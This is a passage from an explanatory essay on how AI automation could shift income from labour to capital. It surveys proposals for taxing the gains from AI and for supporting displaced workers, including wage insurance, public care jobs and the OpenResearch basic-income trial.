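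Obsolescence may also be less of an obstacle than Albrecht suggests. In the interview with Patel, Trammell pointed out that machines could quickly become cheaper relative to the things people consume. Chips become obsolete largely because the same computing power costs less the following year. If the $1,000 chip costs $700 a year later, a new one needs to earn only $231 to give investors their 33%. After ten years at that rate, it would cost about $28 and need to earn about $9. Investors could therefore keep adding chips even as each one earned less. If progress stopped, most of the obsolescence would too, and the required return would fall to a few per cent plus ordinary wear.

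Trammell accepts that the accumulation could stop if people lost interest in what machines make. If people soon had all the machine-made goods they wanted, the value of those goods could fall faster than their quantity rose, and labour's share of income could even increase. Computing followed this pattern until recently, with the world spending a declining share of its income on transistors even as their number grew vastly.

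Trammell's central prediction is that new products will prevent this, though he says it could go either way. Someone in medieval Mongolia who foresaw automation might have predicted that people would soon have enough yogurt, tents and transport by horse, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. But people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Imas has some evidence that people value human work for its own sake. In an experiment with real money, buyers offered much more for an art print when a person had made it than when AI had. But their offers for the human-made print dropped a lot when they learned there were 500 copies, which suggests that mass production removes the extra value.

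Even if most people had enough of everything, a few might never stop accumulating wealth. Patel's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who could spend far more of Meta's money on himself but leaves most of it in the company to build data centres. Someone who reinvests everything ends up owning more of the economy than someone who spends, and if robots build the data centres, none of that investment goes to wages. Imas replied that rich industrialists have usually wanted admiration, and built libraries to get it. Trammell answered that some did want to accumulate for ever, but they died and left the money to heirs or foundations that spent it. Much longer lives, or trusts that nobody can break, could let such fortunes keep growing. This is speculative, but it does not require many such people.

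Trammell and Patel can therefore defend most of their forecast against Albrecht. They haven't shown that labour's share will go to zero, because that depends on what people will want to buy. Imas notes that economists lack the data to measure such demand even for today's goods. But their case for extreme inequality depends only on a large and lasting rise in capital's share while ownership stays as concentrated as it is now.

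### Absolute and relative living standards

Extreme inequality doesn't necessarily make most people poor. If the richest 1% of a country receive 96% of its income and everyone else shares the remaining 4% equally, its Gini coefficient is 0.95. With an average income of $100,000, each person outside the top 1% gets about $4,000. If growth then multiplies every income by 25, each of them gets about $101,000 and the Gini is still 0.95. But a country where the poorest quarter had no income could have the same Gini, and the same growth would still leave that quarter with no income.

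With enough growth, even modest savings could support a family. Trammell says in the interview that a little saving would buy a lot, because either returns would be very high or machine-made goods would quickly become cheap. Beren reports that the median family that directly owns shares has $30,000 in them. At a return of 5% after inflation, that pays $1,500 a year. At 30% it would pay $9,000, and if the family could leave it all invested for ten years, it would grow to more than $400,000. However, a family that has just lost its wages may have to sell the shares within months. Only 19% of families own shares directly, and 44% own none in any form.

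Cheaper goods would help people without savings only if they had some income. Even then, they would have to outbid much richer people for well-located land or another person's time.

People disagree about whether inequality would matter if everyone had plenty. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, sees nothing wrong with some people owning galaxies if everyone else is rich, safe and healthy. By Zvi's account, Patel would find it hard to justify the heirs of Google's co-founder Larry Page owning galaxies, even if ordinary people had $10 million a year. Zvi cites a review of many studies, published in *Nature*, which concluded that economic inequality does not in itself mean worse well-being or mental health. That is somewhat reassuring about present-day countries, but none of them has had an income Gini near 0.95, and most of their citizens could improve their position by working.

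The economist Tom Holden argues that inequality in consumption matters more than inequality in wealth. An owner who receives $1 billion a year and reinvests $999 million of it lives on $1 million. The reinvested money can make other people better off if it pays for better medicines or cheaper housing. On this view, living standards differ less than a wealth Gini close to 1 suggests.

But wealth that nobody spends on consumption can still buy power. Zvi considers this the best reason to worry about inequality. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who fears that rich people will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons and buy up news media. Graham used to say that technology billionaires didn't do such things, but he can no longer say so. Because wealth can buy political power, relative wealth matters for absolute living standards too. In a very rich economy, a small tax could give everyone without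 capital a comfortable income, but only while the government kept collecting it. A small group that owned nearly everything would have a reason to resist the tax and the money to do so.

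## How much would need redistributing, and what could be taxed

Governments could keep most people's incomes up by taxing those who gain from AI and paying out the money. The amount needed depends on growth as well as on the labour share. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, starts from an identity:

labour income = output × labour share

Suppose that without AI, output per person would grow by 2% a year and workers would keep receiving 60% of it. If AI raises growth to 5%, output per person after ten years is 34% larger than it would have been (1.05^10 / 1.02^10 ≈ 1.34). Workers' share could then fall to about 45% (60% / 1.34) without workers as a group earning less than they would have without AI. With growth of 10%, it could fall to 28%.

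If the labour share falls further, transfers have to fill the gap. Tabarrok's most extreme case follows the predictions of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In that case, growth is 10% and the labour share drops to 22.9%, leaving a gap of about 5.3% of output, which Tabarrok considers manageable.

But labour's share could fall well below 22.9% if AI did nearly all work. The table repeats the calculation for harder cases and shows the transfer needed after ten years, as a share of output.

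| Yearly growth | Labour share 30% | Labour share 10% | Labour share 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 50% | 55% |
| 5% | 15% | 35% | 40% |
| 10% | None | 18% | 23% |
| 20% | None | 2% | 7% |
| 31% | None | None | None |

With a labour share of 5%, output would have to be twelve times what it would have been without AI. Reaching that in ten years would take growth of about 31% a year. China grew by about 10% a year in its fastest decades, and no large economy has come near 31%. Forecasts for the United States are usually much lower. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines four scenarios. In the most disruptive one, output after thirty years is 35% higher than it would have been without AI. With Tabarrok's 5% growth, output would be almost that much higher after ten years.

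The gap also depends on how soon the labour share falls. With 10% growth and a labour share of 10%, the gap is 18% of output after ten years and 3% after twenty. If the share fell to 10% by the third year, the gap that year would be 38%, because the economy would have had little time to grow.

A transfer of 18% of output would be about as large as everything American governments now pay to households, roughly 16% of GDP. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts all US taxes at about 25% of GDP. Adding 18 points would bring the total to 43%, close to what France and Denmark collect. The total could be nearer 30% if the rest of government cost no more than it would have without AI, since the economy would be more than twice as large. But Dynan and colleagues note that federal spending outside the largest benefit programmes has stayed roughly stable relative to GDP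 over long periods.

Keeping people out of poverty would cost less than replacing their wages. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying everyone $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest, and about a sixth of GDP. If the economy grew 10% a year for ten years, the same payment would cost about 6% of GDP.

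### Losses within the total

Workers as a group can break even while many of them lose badly, as Tabarrok acknowledges. Suppose output is 100 and labour receives 60, split equally between office workers and other workers. Output then rises to 134 and labour's share falls to 45%, so labour still receives 60. If office workers now earn 15 and the others 45, no transfer is needed under Tabarrok's formula. Yet office workers have lost half their income, and replacing it would take 11% of output.

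*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models these differences in an economy with three kinds of worker. Some do work that AI can also do, such as customer service or routine coding. Others, such as machine learning engineers, help to build AI and are also useful elsewhere. A third group, including nurses and managers, neither builds AI nor competes with it. As AI improves, output rises, but the wages of people who compete with AI fall because employers won't pay them more than the AI costs. Nurses' and managers' pay rises in line with output, and engineers' pay rises faster.

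Taxing the engineers' gains could cover the other workers' losses. The tax rate needed to keep displaced workers' consumption at its old level rises at first and later falls, because a smaller percentage of the engineers' growing income can cover a fixed amount. The rate must keep rising if displaced workers are to keep their old share of output. Such a tax depends on a large group of well-paid people whom AI can't replace. If AI could also build AI, the money would have to come from AI's owners.

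### People who already live without a job

The United States has about 159 million jobs and more than 340 million people, so most people already don't have one. They are mainly children, pensioners, students, carers, and people who are ill or between jobs. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that countries therefore already know how to support people who don't work, and can pay for generous unemployment benefits, child allowances, education and health care out of general taxation. Americans move from a job into joblessness more than 60 million times a year, and Bruenig sees displacement by AI as the same kind of event.

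That is good evidence that a state can deliver money and services to people without jobs, but weaker evidence that it could keep paying if wages disappeared, because much of the money now comes from people who work. A country with twice as many people out of work would need to spend more on benefits and find new sources of revenue.

### The shrinking tax base

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing wages. A higher rate brings in more from each hour of work, but people work fewer hours, so beyond some point revenue falls. If s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly hours respond to take-home pay, the maximum is

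revenue / output = s / (1 + εs)

If people work about 5% less when their take-home pay falls by 10%, ε is 0.5. The most a government could then collect from wages is 46% of output if the labour share is 60%, but only 9.5% if the labour share is 10%, and collecting that 9.5% would mean taxing wages at 95%. With a 10% share, revenue could still rise in dollars if output grew fast enough, but to keep spending today's share of GDP, the government would have to raise most of the money from sources other than wages.

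Income that moves from wages to capital remains taxable, but at lower rates. Dynan and colleagues put the average tax rate of the richest fifth of US households at 25.9%, and assume that these households would pay about 15% on extra capital income from AI. They get the 15% by averaging a rate of about 10% on new investments, for which companies get generous deductions, with a rate of 28% on existing assets and unusually high profits, then lowering the result to account for evasion.

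In their most disruptive scenario, where capital receives all the gains, faster growth leaves federal debt lower by 49% of GDP after thirty years. If the richest fifth received the gains as both wages and capital income, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP.

Tabarrok suggests compensating workers partly by cutting federal payroll taxes, which raise about 6% of GDP, and taxing consumption instead. This would help while wages were still a large part of income, but payroll taxes raise less as labour's share falls. If today's rates raise 6% of GDP when labour's share is 60%, they would raise about 2.3% at a share of 22.9% and 1% at a share of 10%. With a 22.9% share, abolishing them would cover less than half of the 5.3% gap in Tabarrok's extreme case.

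### What governments could tax instead

There are many proposals for taxing AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and employers who automate. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (summer 2026) described plans that included taxes on the energy data centres use and on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. Some taxes are meant mainly to change behaviour, like the automation tax that would stop firms from destroying one another's sales. The table compares taxes as ways to pay for transfers.

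| Tax on | What the government charges for | How people might avoid it | When it would raise most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | What households buy | Buying abroad or off the books, or not spending | Early, and for as long as owners spend their income |
| Capital income | Profits, interest, dividends and gains | Moving profits or machines abroad, or investing less | Late, as capital's share grows |
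| Wealth | The value of what people own | Emigrating, or undervaluing private companies | After fortunes have grown |
| Land | The value of a site without its buildings | Disputing the valuation | At any time, but little unless land becomes scarce |
| Compute | Chips and data centres | Building them abroad | Late |
| Robots | Machines that do physical work | Using them abroad, or disputing what counts as a robot | Late |
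| AI usage | Tokens or other AI output | Changing how to count tokens, or running models privately | Early |

Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption first. Under a 25% consumption tax, $100 buys $80 of goods, whether the money comes from wages or old savings. The tax therefore has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth, as long as people eventually spend that wealth.

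A steady consumption tax also gives people no reason to save less, so savers keep financing new machines. Someone who invests the $100 for a year at 10% can then buy $88 of goods, which is 10% more than the $80 they could buy now. A 25% tax on capital income would cut the return on saving from 10% to 7.5%.

Raising today's US revenue entirely through a consumption tax would take a rate of about 37.5%, because consumption is about two thirds of income. Raising 43% of GDP would take roughly 65%. High rates encourage smuggling and unreported sales, and lead people to do more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood therefore suggest that taxing different goods at different rates could become worthwhile, though most economists now consider it a needless complication.

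Poor people usually pay a larger share of their income in consumption taxes than rich people do, because they save less. Equal payments to everyone would more than reverse this. At a tax rate of 37.5%, a person who buys $20,000 of goods pays $7,500 and one who buys $1 million pays $375,000, but both receive the same payment.

### Owners who don't spend

A consumption tax raises little from an owner who reinvests everything. If consumption fell from two thirds of output to one third, the rate needed to collect 25% of output would double to 75%. Taxes on capital income or wealth don't depend on what owners spend.

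Taxing what economists call rent, the profit beyond what an investor needed to go ahead, discourages investment the least of any tax on capital income. If investors would build a data centre for a return of 8% and it earns 30% because it has no competitors, the government could tax the extra 22 percentage points heavily and they would still build it. In practice, part of a 30% return may also compensate investors for the risk of losing everything, and a tax that makes no allowance for losses discourages risky projects.

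Rents from AI might also come too late for the first displaced workers. In Jackson and Kanik's model, when one company controls AI, its profits initially grow more slowly than the losses of workers who compete with AI, so a profit tax can't cover those losses until later. Bruenig doubts that AI companies will ever earn such profits, because customers can switch easily among hundreds of models, many of them free to download. Fierce competition would benefit customers but leave little profit for a special tax to collect.

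Land is another source of rent. Taxing it doesn't reduce the supply, and owners can't move it abroad. Korinek and Lockwood also include radio spectrum, satellite orbits and some unique datasets. But land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, so even a 100% tax would raise less than that. Officials would also have to separate the value of a site from the value of the buildings on it.

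A wealth tax applies even when an owner sells nothing and draws no income. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that Californian billionaires paid individual income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth a year from 2023 to 2025. However, a wealth tax takes a smaller share of the return from owners whose wealth grows faster. A yearly rate of 2% takes 40% of a 5% return but only 10% of a 20% return. It is also unclear whether the US constitution allows a federal wealth tax.

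Korinek and Lockwood think direct taxes on capital would become essential if most output never reached human consumers. This could happen if a few people owned the AI industry and already had all they wanted, or if AI systems controlled the capital themselves. Taxing this capital more now would leave less of it to grow and be taxed later. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If the capital were worth five times yearly output, that tax would raise about a fifth of output. Another standard assumption about how people value future consumption gives a rate of 11%, so these figures are only rough guides.

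### Chips, robots and tokens

A token tax looks easy to collect because AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a US proposal to spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, argues that they are easy to audit and less likely than a higher corporation tax to hold back innovation.

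But tokens are a poor measure of value. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports an estimate that the price per token has fallen about two-hundredfold a year. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the tax is $1. If the price falls to 5 cents, the tax is twenty times the price. A company could also reduce its tax by redesigning its models to pack more text into each token. A tax set as a percentage of revenue avoids both problems. Other units can be just as arbitrary. A bill by Senator Mark Kelly would tax "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data, as the tax columnist Leahey (2026) points out, although the value of 10 kilobytes varies enormously.

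Businesses also use AI to make other things, so a token tax can raise the cost of producing them. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers buy them, as a value-added tax does by refunding the tax businesses pay on their purchases. They would wait to tax compute and robots until the later stage, when people no longer consume most of what the economy produces.

Growiec and colleagues object to token taxes on a more basic ground: the income from AI software won't last. In their full-automation scenario, companies can copy software onto any available hardware, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of chips, robots and other equipment. Software's share of income may rise sharply at first, while there is plenty of equipment for it to run, but it then falls towards zero. It also declines if AI can do only some essential tasks.

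Early on, a token tax might reduce inequality more than a tax on equipment, because fewer people own AI software than equipment. But it would raise less as software's share of income fell. A 30% tax on software income would raise 3% of output if software earned 10% of all income, and 0.3% if it earned 1%. A tax on physical capital would keep raising money. If capital received all income, and the government taxed half of it and divided the revenue equally among everyone, the Gini coefficient would halve. A Gini of 0.90 would fall to 0.45, close to the 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution. This assumes that owners wouldn't respond to the tax by hiding income or investing less.

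Growiec and colleagues do not model monopoly in detail. If a few companies could keep charging far more than their models cost to run, software might keep a large share. The price of a token also pays for the chips that produced it, so a percentage tax on customers' spending on AI would reach some of the income from hardware. Its revenue would therefore fall more slowly than revenue from a tax on software alone. The tax would still miss companies that run models on their own chips.

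### Capital taxes and wages

Albrecht objects to taxing capital because workers may end up paying the tax. Suppose savers want a return of 4% after tax. If the government takes a fifth of the return, an investment must earn 5% before tax to be worth making. Investors stop building machines that would earn less, so workers have fewer machines and produce less. Eventually, savers get 4% after tax again, and wages are lower.

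In the standard competitive model, for small changes,

percentage fall in wages = percentage rise in the cost of capital × capital's share / labour's share

If capital earns 40% of income, a tax that raises the cost of using machines by 3% lowers wages by 2%. If capital earns 70%, wages fall by 7%. In both cases, workers as a group lose about as much in wages as the tax raises. If the government gives the revenue to displaced workers, people who still have jobs are supporting those who don't. The easier it is to replace people with machines, the more the stock of machines shrinks in response to the tax. Albrecht therefore argues that the capital tax Trammell and Patel propose would do harm in the economy they expect.

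This result describes the long run and assumes that savers insist on a fixed return. Owners can't recover what they have already spent on a data centre, so a new tax falls on them at first. A tax on rents doesn't stop investors from building. Very rich people who would reinvest their income at almost any return might bear much of a capital tax themselves. If savers respond less than Albrecht assumes, workers lose less in wages than the tax raises.

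The objection is much weaker under full automation. In Restrepo's model, long-run wages don't depend on the number of chips, so building fewer wouldn't lower wages unless it also slowed the research that raises productivity across the economy. Wages would also be a tiny share of income. A capital tax would still slow growth, and Korinek and Lockwood prefer a consumption tax even under full automation. But if evasion limits how high the consumption tax can go, they find that some tax on capital is worthwhile, because the first few percentage points move money to people who need it more and barely change how much owners save.

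Albrecht notes that governments could tax consumption or land even in an economy without wages, so Trammell and Patel overstate their case when they call a capital tax essentially the only remedy for extreme inequality. Governments would struggle most in the decades before wages disappeared, when capital already earned 70% of income but most people still needed their wages. During that period, taxing consumption and rents would do less harm than a broad tax on capital.

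### Capital that moves abroad

Owners can also escape a capital tax by investing in another country. A data centre can serve distant customers, and a company can assign its software patents to a subsidiary in a tax haven. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect heavy avoidance unless countries coordinate their taxes. An agreement would have to include nearly every country that could host data centres, because each of them could gain investment by staying out. Albrecht adds that even under a worldwide tax, owners could spend their money instead of building machines.

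Governments could collect the money before anyone builds the machines. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that countries cap the total number of chips and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Growiec and colleagues regard this as equivalent to a capital tax that is harder to evade, since a company can't build without a permit. The scheme would still require an agreement between countries and close inspection of factories.

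A country can do more on its own if it taxes sales to its residents, because moving a data centre doesn't move the customers. Consumption taxes work this way, as do digital services taxes, which take a percentage of what people pay for online services. But these taxes raise much less than the wages they would have to replace. Suppose a company pays its accountants $30 million a year and then switches to a foreign AI service that costs $3 million. A 20% tax on that service raises $600,000, whereas a 25% tax on the accountants' pay raised $7.5 million. If the company passes its savings on to customers, they may spend more on other things that the government can tax. If it keeps them as profit, the government has to tax the company or its owners, who may live abroad.

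## Insurance, public jobs and cash for people who lose their pay

Governments that tax the gains from AI also have to decide who receives the money and on what conditions. Someone who can find another job in a few months needs different help from someone whose whole occupation has disappeared. Anthropic (2026) therefore arranges its proposals for the United States by how high unemployment rises.

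| Unemployment | Main measures | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep staff, investment accounts for everyone | Help people change jobs |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments to people who have used them up, rules to slow displacement | Support people through a long search |
| Above any earlier peak | Lasting income support, new taxes, publicly funded care and community work, possibly a basic income | Replace wages for a large part of the workforce |

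US unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, so the last row describes higher unemployment than in the Great Depression, though with record output. Even in that case, Anthropic does not endorse a basic income, but it lists the idea as an option to research. It also warns that some early measures could do harm later because they tie income more closely to employment, and a society with few jobs may need to loosen that tie.

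The unemployment rate can be a misleading trigger for aid because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose 95 people have jobs, five are looking for one, and six of the 95 are then laid off. Unemployment rises from 5% to 11% if all six look for work, but only to 5.3% if they all give up. In late 2026 the actual rate was below 5%, although white-collar employment was shrinking. Anthropic recommends also watching wages, labour force participation and the labour share.

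Anthropic would support rules that slow displacement if unemployment reached around 10%, provided they applied to every firm, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. The ten firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* face the same problem. Anthropic sells the technology, and uniform rules would cost it less than slowing down alone. The company says it is willing to pay its fair share, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* commits $200 million to research, including trials of policies like these.

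### Insuring workers against a pay cut

Wage insurance, unlike unemployment insurance, pays people who have found a new job but earn less in it. In a statement published by Brookings (2015), the economist Robert Litan argued that many laid-off workers can't return to jobs that pay as much as their old ones. Wage insurance encourages them to take a new job quickly and makes the pay cut easier to bear. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) proposes a costed scheme for workers displaced by AI.

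The United States has run wage insurance on a small scale for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Workers qualified if they were at least 50 and their new job paid less than the old one and no more than $50,000 a year. The government paid half the difference for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. A machinist whose pay fell from $60,000 to $44,000 would have received $8,000 a year and reached the limit after 15 months. Congress let the program close to newly displaced workers in 2022.

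The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive measured the effect by comparing workers who were just old enough to qualify with workers who were slightly too young. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The government recovered the cost, because it paid less in unemployment benefits and collected more tax. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s offered to replace 75% of lost earnings for up to two years, but this hardly sped up the return to work.

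Wage insurance with payments this small is cheap. If a million workers a year each collected the full $10,000, the gross cost would be $10 billion, or about 0.03% of US output. But $10,000 does little for someone who has lost a well-paid office job. The product manager in Citrini's story, whose pay fell by $135,000 a year, would reach the limit in under two months. A scheme for office workers would need much higher limits, and its largest payments would go to people who had earned the most.

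Training often accompanies these payments. Studies that Anthropic cites find mixed results for traditional government retraining, but shorter programmes that work with particular employers have raised participants' incomes considerably, probably because those employers already know which jobs they need to fill. Since the programmes depend on these openings, they can't expand much further than hiring does.

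Firms could also cut hours instead of staff. If AI reduces the work in an office of 100 people by a fifth, the employer can dismiss 20 of them or have everyone work 32 hours a week instead of 40. The shorter week spreads the loss, and if the firm shares its savings, nobody has to take a pay cut. But Sperling notes in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* that American employers pay for health insurance per person, not per hour, so sharing the same work among more people costs them more.

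### Why insurance depends on new jobs

Ordinary unemployment benefits in the United States last about six months, and many unemployed people never receive them. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* notes that freelancers and gig workers usually neither pay into the system nor collect from it. Graduates looking for a first job have no earlier wage to insure. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 did not rise in line with known increases in unemployment, which researchers blame partly on differences in state rules.

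Anthropic proposes lengthening unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment rises. It also proposes monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits, and to new graduates and others who have searched for some time without finding work. Solon and Gramm object in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that safety nets like these have failed before and could idle millions of workers. But studies of the last two deep recessions that Anthropic cites found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending.

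Insurance works by spreading the losses of a few people across many, so it fails when too many lose at once. Suppose a scheme pays everyone without a job half their old wage, and a levy on the people still working covers the cost. If everyone's wage was the same, the levy is

levy = 0.5 × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of workers without a job. At 5% the levy is 2.6% of pay, and at 10% it is 5.6%. At 25% it is nearly 17%, and at 50% the remaining workers would have to give up half their pay. Beyond two thirds, the levy would exceed everything they earned.

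Insurance is also designed for temporary losses. Someone who loses a job at 40 and never finds another needs an income for 25 years until retirement. Wage insurance pays them nothing, because it only covers people who find a new job. Unemployment benefits could continue, but it would be hard to justify paying a former lawyer four times as much as a former receptionist for decades when neither could find work. Anthropic suggests moving payments towards the same minimum for everyone as benefits last longer, which would make them more like a basic income.

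A program's budget matters as well as its design. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning's proposal to assist workers displaced by automation, starting at about $700 million a year. That would provide $7,000 each for 100,000 people, but $70 each for ten million. Mittal and Manning would let the budget grow with displacement, possibly by taxing the AI revenue of very large firms.

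The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) considers health insurance the main obstacle to a long-term unemployment programme in the United States. People who lose their jobs can usually keep their employer's plan for a time, but only by paying the employer's share as well as their own. The average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, according to the health research group KFF. A displaced worker could therefore spend all of a generous benefit on insurance. Countries that fund health care from general taxes don't have this problem.

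### Paying people to do work that needs doing

Edwards suggests letting unemployed people choose a public job instead of benefits. Sperling would go much further and have governments use the gains from AI to hire millions of workers in care, education and counselling. He argues that the country already lacks these workers because nobody pays for them. He calls the jobs "double dignity jobs", because they would give the worker a decent living and help someone else live well.

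Sperling's examples suggest that the need is real. Only about 1.5 million trained workers support the 8 to 16 million Americans with disabilities such as autism, Down syndrome or cerebral palsy, and about 40% of those workers leave within a year. Eight million pupils attend schools with no counsellor. Brookings' *A people-first vision for the future of work* describes a future with small classes, nurses who have time for their patients, and care for old people in their own homes.

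Sperling estimates that governments could fund 20 million such jobs at $75,000 each, or $1.5 trillion a year, just under 5% of US output. That is more than 60% of today's white-collar employment as counted in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, so the plan could absorb a very large loss of office work. The net cost would be lower, because the new workers would pay tax and draw fewer benefits. Sperling also expects savings on hospitals, prisons and long-term unemployment, and cites returns of $7 to $10 for every dollar spent on good preschools. Estimates that high come mostly from small, intensive programmes. A randomized study of Tennessee's state preschools found that children who attended were doing worse by the sixth grade than those who didn't.

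The need to train and manage new workers would limit how quickly the plan could grow. A programme that hired two million people a year would take ten years to reach 20 million. Sperling doesn't claim that every programmer could or should become a carer. He cites research by David Autor and colleagues on American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition. Employment there eventually recovered through health, education and other services, but the new jobs went more to people entering the workforce than to those who had lost factory jobs.

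A government could choose to employ people even where AI would do the work more cheaply, as long as voters accepted the cost. The choice between a public job and a cash payment would then depend on whether work is worth something to people beyond the wage.

### What people lose besides pay

In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the Austrian village of Marienthal after its textile factory closed. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed fewer library books and took less part in clubs. Men walked slowly and struggled to account for their day. Jahoda later argued that a job provides a timetable, social contact, a shared purpose, status and regular activity as well as money. The village was also very poor, so the researchers could not fully separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income.

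In later research, Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed the same German households over several years in the 1980s and found that unemployment reduced life satisfaction by much more than the lost income could explain. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania rose by 50% to 100% in the year after a mass layoff and were still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. Lower and less stable earnings may explain a good part of that increase.

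These harms might be smaller in a society where few people worked. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied when they retired, even though they had no job before or after. This is probably because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. If much of the distress comes from failing to meet the expectation to work, it could fade as that expectation does, although that might take a generation.

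In refugee camps in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to paid work, cash of equal value or neither. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. But the refugees had very little else to do, while a former accountant with a comfortable income would have many other ways to spend the day.

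Critics of public job schemes object that made-up jobs wouldn't provide the same benefits as ordinary ones. People may value a job because someone needs the result, and workers who know a machine could do their work better for a few cents may feel like children being kept busy. Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell found that only about 5% of European workers thought their job wasn't useful, but that those workers had worse mental well-being than others. Some of them may have judged their jobs harshly because they were already unhappy.

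Evidence from Marienthal itself suggests that created jobs can help. From 2020, the Austrian employment service offered a subsidised job to everyone in the municipality who had been out of work for at least a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the scheme, partly by randomly choosing some participants to start before others. They found gains in income, daily structure, social contact and sense of purpose, but not in physical health. The scheme was small and voluntary, and most of the participants' neighbours had ordinary jobs. The findings are therefore better evidence about a job guarantee in today's economy than in one where AI does most of the work.

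The objection is strongest against work that exists only to occupy people, but weaker against the jobs Sperling proposes, such as helping families with disabled children, because those families can tell whether they are getting help. Still, not everyone would value a public job more than cash. Korinek asks whether work should be mandatory if incomes no longer depend on it. Anthropic treats the idea that work gives people something income can't as a value judgement that future generations may not share. Its case for public spending on care also rests on existing staff shortages.

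Sperling prefers aid that carries some obligation. He cites a finding by the policy analyst Bharat Ramamurti that Americans would favour aid based on effort or contribution over unconditional aid by two to one if machines did almost all paid work. Sperling would count serious unpaid care for relatives as a contribution. Someone would then have to decide which care was serious enough, and he acknowledges that people have lost help because past work requirements involved too much paperwork.

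### A trial of $1,000 a month

Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure, quoted in Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*, also requires the payment to be high enough for a life free of economic insecurity. From November 2020 to October 2023, OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund, ran the largest American test of unconditional monthly cash.

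The researchers recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois whose household incomes were at most three times the federal poverty line. They randomly chose 1,000 to receive $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups show the effect of the extra $950 a month.

In the revised version of the employment paper by Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, recipients worked one to two hours less per week than the control group and earned about $2,000 less a year. The share of recipients in work or looking for it was 3.9 percentage points lower. The first version, published in July 2024, reported smaller differences of 2 percentage points in this share and about $1,500 in earnings. In the revised figures, recipients' own income fell by about 18 cents for each extra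 dollar of cash, so they were still more than $9,000 a year better off than the control group.

Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and no significant increase in education overall, though younger recipients may have studied more. This counts against the hope that a secure income leads many people to retrain or wait for better work, at least within three years.

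Recipients' households spent at least $300 a month more than those in the control group, mainly on housing, food and cars. They built up more savings but also took on more debt, and their net worth hardly changed. Stress fell and food security improved in the first year, but neither gain lasted. Recipients used more hospital care. Surveys and blood tests showed no improvement in physical health, and mental health was no better than in the control group after the first year.

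These results are weak evidence about a country where AI has taken most office jobs. Recipients were poor, and most had work or could find it, since employers were hiring eagerly for much of the trial. They received the money on top of their wages. Someone who loses a $70,000 salary and now gets $12,000 is in a very different position, even if the payment is the same.

The trial also lasted only three years. People who know a payment will stop have good reason to keep their jobs, so a permanent payment might reduce work by more. The trial also covered too few people to change the economy around them. If everyone in a city received $1,000 a month, landlords might raise rents, employers might have to raise wages for unpleasant work, and not having a job might become more acceptable. And no one in the trial paid higher taxes to fund it.

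A study in rural Kenya tested something closer to a universal, lasting payment. The charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about $22 a month for twelve years. After two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that people worked no less overall, though many had moved from wage work into small businesses. But the money came from abroad, and the villagers had lacked the cash to start businesses. An unemployed analyst in Chicago may have savings but find that AI can run any business she could start more cheaply.

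Working less would also matter less in an economy with few jobs. When a nurse works two hours less a week, patients lose two hours of her care, but if AI can do someone's work for a dollar an hour, the economy loses little when that person stops. The trial's findings on employment are therefore a reason for caution about basic income now, but a much weaker reason after full automation.

### What a basic income would cost

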